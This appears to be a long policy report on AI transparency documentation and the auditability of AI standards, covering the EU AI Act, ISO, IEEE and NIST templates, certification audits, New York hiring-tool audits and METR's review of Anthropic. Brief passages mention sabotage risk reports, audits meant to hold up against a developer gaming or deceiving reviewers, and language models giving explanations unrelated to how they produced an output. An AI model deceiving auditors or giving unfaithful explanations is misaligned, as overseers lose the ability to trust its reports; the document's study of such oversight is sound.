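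The AI Act sets separate documentation duties for different readers. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation covering its design, data, test reports and risk management before the system goes on the market. Authorities can demand this documentation, but the public normally cannot. Article 13 requires instructions that let deployers interpret the system's output and use it properly. For the ranking software, the instructions must state how accurate it is, what could make it fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

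Article 50 of the AI Act covers people who encounter AI directly. The University of Greifswald's *EU Commission Opens Consultation on Draft Guidelines for AI Transparency Obligations* summarises the duties, which began on 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and add machine-readable labels to generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition, among other things. The European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) opened on 8 May, so companies had the draft guidelines for less than three months before the duties began.

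Job applicants never interact with the software that ranks their CVs, so Article 50 does not help them. They depend instead on Article 26, which requires employers to tell applicants that they use such a system, and Article 86, which lets applicants ask what part the system played in a decision that significantly harms them.

| Reader | What they might want to know | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|
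| Authority | Whether the tests support the claimed accuracy | Technical documentation, and logs on request |
| Employer | When not to trust a ranking | Instructions for use |
| Rejected applicant | Whether a career break cost them an interview | Notice that the employer uses the system, and an explanation on request |
| Journalist or researcher | Whether older people do worse at many employers | An entry in a public database, normally with the instructions for use |

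The researcher gets the least useful answer, because finding a pattern takes results from many employers and the Act does not require anyone to publish those results.

### Lists, levels and logs

The transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, explains what each item of information means and why it matters to different groups, according to ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). The items fall into four levels. For the ranking software, the context level covers the effect on older jobseekers, the system level covers how recruiters use the list, the model level covers the accuracy of the language model, and the dataset level covers where the past hiring decisions came from.

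These distinctions help a supplier and a customer talk about the same thing. For example, the model may put applications in a sensible order while the system around it shows recruiters only the first 20. But a taxonomy does not determine how much to disclose. One company may publish 50 pages and another a paragraph using the same terms. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the text. DIN, the German standards body, offers a free 78-page specification on a related subject, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026).

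IEEE 7001, published in 2022, measures transparency on separate scales for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. *IEEE P7001* (2021), by Alan Winfield and colleagues who helped write the standard, describes the levels. For users, level 1 is a manual with examples and level 2 is interactive training. At level 3, a recruiter could ask the ranking software why an application came 22nd. At level 4, the recruiter could ask where it would have come without the career break. A level 5 system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs.

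An employer could write "level 4 for recruiters" into a contract, which is much clearer than "appropriate transparency". However, the levels describe only the kind of explanation available, not whether it is true. When a language model explains a ranking, the reason it gives can be fluent but have little to do with how it produced the ranking.

Logs avoid this problem because the system records events as they happen. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logs but no longer covers transparency and human oversight. In March, the Serbian standards body registered a Part 3 for both topics (ISS, 2026), but by July Portail Qualité listed transparency as Part 2 and only human oversight as Part 3. The German public enquiry on Part 3 closed on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

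The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires providers to work out which events to log. The events must help people analyse hazardous situations, notice substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and supervise its daily use. The ranking software might record its version number, each ranking and every change to the number of names a recruiter sees. An event can also be something that should have happened but did not, such as a recruiter opening the application in 22nd place.

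The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. The draft adds that if a harm is irreversible, they must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. This could matter to a job applicant who learns of a pattern of discrimination two years later, but the provider decides whether losing a chance at a job is irreversible.

The draft defines traceability as the ability of an authority or the provider to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working. It does not mention the applicant. Providers also cannot apply the draft without three other documents, which cover quality management, risk management and logging in general. The logging document is the international draft ISO/IEC 24970, which contains a common information model for logs, according to iTeh Standards. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 reached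 its final draft in the spring of 2026.

### Forms for developers and public bodies

The EU's Model Documentation Form is part of the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers record the model's architecture, size, licence, permitted uses and training process, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The form specifies whether each item may go to the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. Energy figures, for example, are available only to the authorities, on request. The public is not a listed recipient, although the Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training content.

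If the ranking company builds on another firm's language model, it can use the form to check whether the developer allows the model to be used for hiring. It will not find out how the model treats career breaks, because the developer may never have tested that.

NIST's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides draft templates with seven main fields for a dataset and eight for a model. The model fields cover identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identity is required in either template. A company can therefore publish only a name, a version number and a one-line description, and truthfully claim that its document conforms.

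Anyone may write a stricter version, called a profile, for a particular field such as medicine. NIST supplies two default profiles, and they are stricter about data than about models. A company that follows the dataset profile must describe what the data contains and disclose any personal information it knows of. If the dataset has an intended task, the company must also report how it checked that the data suits the task. The model profile recommends publishing test results but does not require it.

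Both templates cover only models, meaning the architecture and the numbers learned in training, and exclude whole AI systems. A filter that blocks harmful answers is therefore outside the scope, even if every customer receives it with the model. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is less mature and that there is little literature to base a standard on. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, disagrees. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group found several research frameworks for documenting systems and argued that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact. At a minimum, it wants NIST to commit to covering systems later. The ranking software supports the group's point, since the harm comes partly from how many names recruiters see.

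The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers algorithmic tools used by public bodies that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with people directly. Central government departments have had to follow it since 2024, as a matter of policy rather than law. Each record has a short plain-language summary and a longer part on who is responsible, how the tool fits into decisions, how people can appeal, which data and models the tool uses, and what the risks are. The two parts reflect research by the consultancy BritainThinks, which worked with 36 members of the public over three weeks in 2021. Participants wanted a few basic facts for themselves and the details for experts who could examine them on the public's behalf.

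### One tool in two records

Suppose a British government department buys the ranking software, here called CareerSort, to sort applications for junior posts. The supplier documents the model under NIST's default profile, and the department publishes a UK record. The entries are invented, but both organisations do roughly what the rules require and little more.

| Topic | Supplier's document (NIST profile) | Department's record (UK standard) |
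|---|---|---|
| Identity | CareerSort 3.1, a language model that ranks job applications; documentation version 2 | CareerSort, for junior administrative posts |
| Terms | Licence for paying customers; no use for dismissals | Supplier's name and how the department bought the tool |
| Purpose | To rank applications | Recruiters could not read 9,000 applications in time |
| Training data | Past hiring decisions from client companies | Past hiring decisions, according to the supplier |
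| Performance | Blank, because the field is only recommended | "Performed well in the supplier's tests" |
| Human role | No separate field | A recruiter makes every rejection |
| Appeals | No separate field | Applicants can email to ask for a second reading |
| Risks | Blank, because nobody has publicly reported harm | Lower rankings after career breaks; quarterly check |

The UK record is much more useful to an applicant, who learns from it that a recruiter should be involved and where to complain. The supplier's document is better for an engineer who wants to know exactly which model the department bought, but it doesn't indicate that recruiters rarely look beyond the first 20 names.

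Neither document contains an error rate. The department may not have one, because the supplier had no duty to publish it and the buyer did not insist. The logs would show whether recruiters really read the applications they reject, but only the department and the supplier hold them. An applicant who ranked 22nd cannot learn why from either document, since both describe the tool in general and not how it handled a particular application.

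### How much organisations disclose

Academics at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of disclosure by large developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

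The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling sharply, but much of this movement comes from changes in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* they let developers submit reports, and developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures account for most of the 21-point rise. They also suggest that companies had kept much of this information private only because nobody had pressed them for it.

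Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. The newcomers alone cannot explain the fall in the average score. Since no company scored below 14, the other nine averaged at most about 53, still below the 2024 average of 58. But the harder indicators and the departure of five companies from the 2024 edition could also have lowered the average. The index is therefore good evidence that most developers disclose little, but weak evidence that they have become more secretive.

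Smaller developers leave out different information. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). About 74 per cent had a section on training, but only 17 per cent covered limitations, 15 per cent evaluation and 2 per cent environmental impact. Developers mostly describe what they did and omit what would take extra work to find out or might put users off.

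Companies in a regulated industry do not necessarily publish more. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Jana Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 AI radiology products with the EU's CE mark, using a questionnaire that covered topics such as training data, ethics and limits on use. The median score was 29 per cent and the highest was 61 per cent. The makers had to prepare detailed technical documentation to obtain the mark, so much of the missing information probably existed but was not public.

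Compliance with the UK standard began slowly. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, counted 33 published records in January 2025, nearly a year after the government made the standard compulsory for its departments. More have appeared since, but calculating a compliance rate would also require a list of all the tools that should have a record.

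New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers that use them to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but many probably used no such tool or had decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, which leaves employers considerable discretion. An applicant who finds no notice cannot tell which explanation is right. Requiring employers to publish a short statement even when they use no tool would solve this.

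### Whether readers understand and act on disclosures

Even complete disclosure helps only if people use it properly. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with about 3,800 participants. People estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the result. Participants who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. However, they were no better at following the model when that would have helped, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them.

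This is a reason to doubt that IEEE 7001's higher levels would make recruiters more careful. A recruiter who receives an explanation for each ranking might check fewer applications. But the participants were not professionals and had little at stake, so an experienced recruiter might do better.

Labels of the kind that Article 50 requires have produced mixed results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the argument changed their views.

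*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true. Many assumed that an AI had written the whole article without supervision, so even an accurate label can mislead readers about AI's role.

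The evidence on documentation for developers is more encouraging. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. The cards apparently helped people find or trust a model, but downloads do not show whether people chose a suitable model.

None of these experiments tested the records that standards prescribe. Researchers could test them by asking 200 personnel managers to choose between two hiring tools, one of which works badly for older applicants. Half of the managers would receive only the suppliers' brochures, and half would also receive completed NIST templates. If the second group chose the faulty tool at least as often as the first, the templates would need redesigning before anyone made them compulsory.

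### Secrets, attackers and empty boxes

Companies object that detailed disclosure gives away trade secrets. Competitors could learn from an exact description of a developer's training data, and Amironesei and Dunietz advise leaving proprietary information out of public documents. But IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, although IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and so may have less to lose than OpenAI or Google. The objection is also much weaker for some kinds of information. A company that publishes its software's error rate for older applicants may lose sales, but it does not reveal how to copy the software.

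A similar objection concerns security. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that test results which help customers can also help attackers. If the ranking company published the phrases that raise an application's rank, applicants would soon include them all. A detailed account of which safeguards fail in the most advanced models could help somebody misuse those models. These risks justify withholding particular test questions and weaknesses, but rarely the overall results.

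Tiered access answers part of both objections. An authority can see the training data, a customer the test reports, and the public a summary. The EU's form works roughly like this, and so do rules that let developers redact their published safety frameworks. The risk is that the public gets very little information, as the radiology products show. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that such disclosure cannot create the trust and accountability that public information makes possible. The report tracked 13 organisations and found uneven progress in publicly documenting what their models do after release.

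Private disclosure also depends on an authority that reads what it receives and asks for more, as the AI Office did after the incidents of summer 2026. Independent researchers might have noticed a problem earlier. A disclosure tier for them would help most with questions that no single customer or regulator has a reason to ask.

The objection about empty boxes is harder to answer because it applies even to documents that conform. An entry such as "Performed well in the supplier's tests" completes the field but tells the reader almost nothing. A buyer can demand more than the template requires, and Amironesei and Dunietz note that a conformity assessment scheme may make recommended fields compulsory. For the ranking software, the most valuable addition would be an error rate for each age group and the number of people tested.

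Somebody would still have to verify the figure. NIST's profile includes an optional cryptographic signature, a code that lets a customer confirm that a file has not changed since the supplier signed it. The signature can prove that the department received CareerSort 3.1, but not that CareerSort 3.1 makes few mistakes. The field for outside evaluations is more relevant to the error rate, but it is also optional.

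Machine-readable formats make omissions easier to find. If all public bodies published their records in the same structured form, a journalist could list every hiring tool with a blank performance field in a few minutes. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend providing a machine-readable version alongside one for human readers. A person who knows about hiring would still have to notice, for example, that a supplier measured its 4 per cent error rate only on applicants under 40.

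## Whether an auditor can check conformity with a standard

If a standard does not require hiring software to be tested on older applicants, a supplier that tested only on applicants under 40 still conforms. A good auditor would notice the gap but would have no clause to cite. Even if the standard required those tests, the auditor would need to see the test data and be able to report a failure without fear of losing the client.

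### What makes a clause auditable

An auditor can check a clause if it identifies what to examine, sets a criterion for passing, requires evidence that will exist at the time of the audit, and allows a test that someone else could repeat with much the same result. For example, an auditor can check "Keep the logs for at least six months" by asking for the log from a day five months ago. "Maintain a healthy risk culture" is hard to check because two auditors could interview the same staff and disagree about what "healthy" means.

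European drafters have to complete a checklist that covers much of what makes conformity with a standard checkable. CEN and CENELEC introduced one in 2021 because more and more drafts still broke the drafting rules when they reached the final vote or were about to be published, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Presentation of the new EC/HAS ESOs Common checklist* (2023). A version shared with the European Commission followed. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, the organisations' central office rejects any draft that arrives without the completed checklist. The guidance allows only requirements that somebody can verify, and bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective.

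The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it would judge the AI standards by the same checklist. The clauses in the right-hand column below, invented for the applicant-ranking software, would probably fail it.

| Criterion in the checklist | A clause that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| The text leaves no room for arbitrary choices | "Use a suitable measure of fairness." |
| Others can reproduce the tests, and the tests fit the legal requirement | "An expert shall confirm that the rankings look reasonable." |
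| The text does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably | "Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy." |
| Requirements concern the product, not the company's competence or resources | "Employ experienced data scientists." |

The last criterion suits a product such as a toy better than a quality management system. Much of EN 18286 concerns how a company runs itself, but the Commission still cited the standard in October 2026, so it presumably applied that criterion loosely.

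### A robustness clause, before and after

Suppose a draft standard for hiring software contains the clause "The system shall be suitably robust to changes in its input." Two auditors could read "robust" differently and require unrelated tests, and both would be applying the clause correctly.

An auditable version has to choose one kind of change:

> Before releasing a version, the provider shall randomly select 299 shortlisted applications from employers whose data it did not use for training. It shall convert each one to another file format, change nothing else and repeat the ranking. All 299 shall remain on the shortlist. The provider shall keep the files, the settings and the results of every attempt while that version is on sale.

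The number comes from a formula that medical device makers use for pass-or-fail checks. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) gives it as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the desired confidence and R is the required reliability. The paper's typical values for high-risk inspections are 95 per cent confidence and 99 per cent reliability, so n is 298.07, which rounds up to 299. If more than one application in 100 would drop off the shortlist, the chance that 299 in a row stay on it is below 5 per cent.

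The words "every attempt" matter because without them a provider could take the test five times and show the auditor only the best result. Software that drops exactly 1 per cent of applications has about a one in 20 chance of passing a single test, but a more than one in five chance of passing at least one of five.

The rule also fails some good products. Software that drops only one application in 1,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time, so two honest testers could easily reach different verdicts on it. Using a larger sample and allowing two failures in 628 gives the same protection against bad software, while the good product passes 97 per cent of the time.

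Language models are also hard to audit because they can rank the same applications differently from one run to the next. Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility in AI as stability of the measured properties when conditions vary in a controlled way, arguing that it cannot mean identical outputs. A tester would fix the settings for a first measurement, then change them as real use would, and report how much the results vary. The provider could supply the test environment so that an outside laboratory can rerun the tests.

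The new clause is easy to audit, but it covers a fairly trivial risk, and someone still has to choose the 99 per cent figure. A clause on older applicants would matter far more, but the tester would need to know applicants' ages and decide which of them were qualified. Drafters under pressure to write verifiable requirements may be tempted to fill a standard with trivial ones, such as rules about file formats.

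### The certifier and its auditors

A company that wants a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, hires a certifier, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds the requirements specific to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the clauses of both standards.

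Each auditor needs university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years' full-time experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work involving AI. They must also have completed 24 hours of training and taken part in at least ten days of audits, or three full audits, in the last five years. A team leader needs more experience, gained under someone who has led ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so audits of information security systems may count instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication.

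The audit team as a whole must know about bias, data quality, impact assessment and the laws that apply to AI. When there are signs of serious harm to people, it must also be able to identify which part of the management system failed. These requirements are sensible, but one year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging a company's model tests, and the rules set no minimum experience in testing models.

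Several rules protect the certifier's independence. The certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out their internal audits under another name. Someone other than the auditors decides whether to grant the certificate. But the company seeking certification chooses the certifier and pays its fee.

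UKAS, Britain's accreditation service, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* that it has finished its pilot for certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001. The first group had seven certifiers, and UKAS listed 12 more in progress. In August 2026, PECB, a company that certifies professionals, announced UKAS accreditation for its certificates for people who audit or set up AI management systems (PECB, 2026).

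### Two stages and a sample

In stage 1, the auditors read the company's AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen. They use these documents to learn how the company designed its management system and to judge whether it is ready for a full audit.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what it promises in its documents. Suppose its policy requires a person to read every application before a rejection. The auditors might interview two of the company's recruiters, watch one at work and examine the records of 30 rejections. If the records show that nobody opened 12 of those applications, the auditors report a nonconformity. They are not allowed to suggest how to fix it, because that would be consulting.

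A certifier can issue a certificate only after the company has corrected any major nonconformity and the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires only interviews, observation and a review of records. Auditors may use other methods, but they do not have to run the software. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their work without it, the audit must wait until the company grants access. The certifier can therefore insist on seeing raw data that its auditors need, but it may lose the client to a certifier that does not.

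| What a buyer might ask | What the certificate tells them |
|---|---|
| Did auditors find a working management system? | Yes, on the basis of a sample |
| Does it cover the product on offer? | Only if the stated scope includes that product |
| Does the company comply with the AI Act? | No; the audit "is not a legal compliance audit" |
| May the supplier put the certificate on the product as a label? | No; the certificate must state that it does not authorise this |
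| How often does the software reject qualified older applicants? | Nothing |

A buyer would learn more from the audit report than from the certificate, but the certifier must keep the report confidential. Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. A careful buyer would also ask the supplier for the statement of applicability, since the certificate has to identify the version it is based on.

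### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The AI Act lets the ranking company assess its own product under a procedure called internal control. The company confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that it developed and monitors the product as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration, and no outsider looks at the software unless an authority later asks.

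A provider of face recognition that has not fully applied harmonised standards must go to a notified body, which has greater powers than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, and gets full access to the training, validation and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It can demand access to the trained model when all other reasonable means have failed. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years.

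The provider can usually choose its notified body, though, and pays for the assessment. The history of medical devices gives reason for caution. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices themselves, but had to act on signs that the devices did not comply. EU rules for medical devices have since made unannounced visits compulsory.

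### Trial assessments of AI systems

Few researchers have published a full trial of an AI assessment. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Gregor Autischer and colleagues assessed a facial emotion recognition system that an art installation uses to change the course of a film. They applied the Fraunhofer catalogue, the German questionnaire for examining individual AI systems, and covered two of its six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

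The documentation of the first version reported about 54 per cent accuracy in choosing among four emotions. When the researchers tested the model, they found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An operator could hardly have used such a score to tell good answers from bad ones, and the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this problem.

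The researchers then rebuilt and reassessed the model. It reached 68 per cent accuracy, above the minimum of 60, and 79 per cent confidence. But accuracy for people over 70 was only 46 per cent. They passed the system on fairness anyway, because they could not find more training data for that group and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the low accuracy for older people would need to be fixed for other uses.

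That may be reasonable for an art installation. But the people who judged the gap acceptable had also built the model, and under the Act the ranking company would likewise judge its own system. The trial is good evidence that testing finds faults that can't be seen in the documents, but it doesn't show whether an independent assessor would have passed the same system.

In *COMPL-AI* (2024), Philipp Guldimann and colleagues translated the EU AI Act's broad requirements into technical ones so that they could test language models against them. They assembled benchmarks, tested 12 models and found that both the models and the benchmarks had weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. A laboratory can repeat these tests, but a regulator might not accept the technical requirements as a correct reading of the law.

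### New York's hiring audits

New York City's law on automated hiring tools has required annual bias audits since 2023. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. This calculation is easy to repeat, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although it can still be sued under discrimination law. The law also does not require auditors to check for age bias.

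The student investigators could not tell which of the employers without a published audit had broken the law. A later review of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller's office (2025) gives a better idea of how hard compliance is to check. City officials had identified one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but when the state's auditors re-examined the same companies, they identified at least 17 potential cases.

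Lara Groves and colleagues had interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found some of the likely causes. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that sell the tools. Clearer definitions would help with the first problem but would not make software companies hand over their data.

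### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how pay affects auditors' work comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers remeasured a random sample of the emissions, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

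Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which honest mistakes would not explain. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a violation as compliance. The plants they audited also cut pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

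The experiment changed several things at once, including random assignment, repeat measurements and a bonus, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve alone. AI certifiers also have international reputations and accreditations to lose, which may make them more careful than Gujarat's auditors were. But the pressure on them comes from the same source, because the ranking company chooses its own certifier.

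Repeating a measurement is a useful check on an auditor only if the standard specifies something measurable. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the two numbers. If a standard requires only "suitable" robustness, a second assessor has nothing to compare, and an auditor who was too lenient can call any disagreement a difference of opinion. Reforming auditors' pay would therefore achieve much less without clauses that auditors can check.

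### Whether certified firms behave differently

Nobody has yet measured the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on the people whom AI systems affect, but research on older management system standards is moderately encouraging. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than those without certification. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive and grew faster than similar companies that did not. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

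Neither study assigned certificates at random. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate and might have improved without one, and comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones only partly corrects for this. The injury result, the weakest of the benefits, is probably the closest parallel to AI because it concerns harm to people rather than the company's own success.

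### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can readily check whether a developer published its safety framework and followed the steps in it. They will find it much harder to check a developer's conclusion that a model remained below a dangerous threshold, because that conclusion may depend on unpublished tests and on how hard the testers tried.

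"Audited" could describe anything from a week with the documents to a year inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Accountants already make a similar distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. A regulator could use such levels to specify how deep an annual audit must go, though nobody has yet shown that the highest level is achievable.

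### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a later report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report had drawn on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

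In the autumn METR made its own assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

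METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate from one benchmark index was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

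Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

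Readers learn METR's conclusion and roughly how much of it they must take on trust, but the redactions keep them from repeating the reasoning. This is still much better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions. The redactions matter more because METR considered much of the hidden evidence open to interpretation, and another expert might have read it differently.

The access proved valuable because the private version of Anthropic's report differed from the public one. The public report, released in August, described the acceleration of the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators from the private data. In its *Review of the "Risks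 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Without the private version, an outsider could have criticised the public wording but not shown how close the company's own estimate was to two. However, METR had access because Anthropic granted it. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on a reviewer, but a developer that dislikes a review can decline the next one. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

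### Which problems better drafting can solve

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whom or what the rule covers | Tools and auditors under New York's law | Better definitions |
| Auditors can pass or fail the same product | "Suitably robust" | A criterion and a repeatable test |
| The answer depends on the method of calculation | 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's acceleration | A method fixed in advance, where science allows |
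| Auditors cannot see the evidence | Data on New York's hiring tools | A legal right of access |
| Readers cannot see the evidence | Anthropic's redactions | A second expert with the same access |
| The client chooses and pays | Gujarat's usual system | Assigned auditors and a common fund |
| The developer judges its own results | The emotion recognition trial | An independent assessor |

Standards bodies can act on the first three. They can also do a little about the others, as ISO/IEC 42006 does by banning consultancy and letting certifiers halt an audit when a client withholds evidence. But a standard cannot force a company to give auditors access to its files or stop it from choosing another certifier. Those changes need a law, or at least a large customer that insists on them.

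Accreditation bodies could borrow one part of the Gujarat experiment without waiting for legislators. They could have a second team repeat a random sample of audits a few months later, without telling the first team in advance which ones. Accreditation bodies already send observers to watch certifiers at work, but auditors will probably take more care when they know an observer is present. Qualified auditors are scarce, and the companies in the sample would have to go through two audits. But if certifiers shared the cost of the repeats, checking one audit in 20 would add only about 5 per cent to their bills.

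## Whether standards can be written fast enough

A committee needs time to replace "suitably robust" with a test that two auditors would run the same way, but the law starts to apply on a fixed date, and companies are waiting for the standard. At a hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, who heads the European Commission's standards policy unit, called for standards to be available when they are needed, especially in fast-moving sectors, according to the EU's advisory committee for employers, workers and civil society (EESC, 2026). Several members of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, think the rush has already gone too far and fear it threatens consensus, which is the main reason anyone accepts rules from a private body.

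### Where the years go

ISO/IEC 42001 took about three years from project plan to publication, and the transparency taxonomy took longer. A standard that supports an EU law takes about twice as long. The Commission put the average for 2024 at 6.1 years from request to citation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026), the Commission took 1.7 years to prepare and adopt a request, CEN and CENELEC took 3.1 years to draft a standard from scratch or 4.4 years if they built on an ISO or IEC text, and submission and citation took another 1.2 years.

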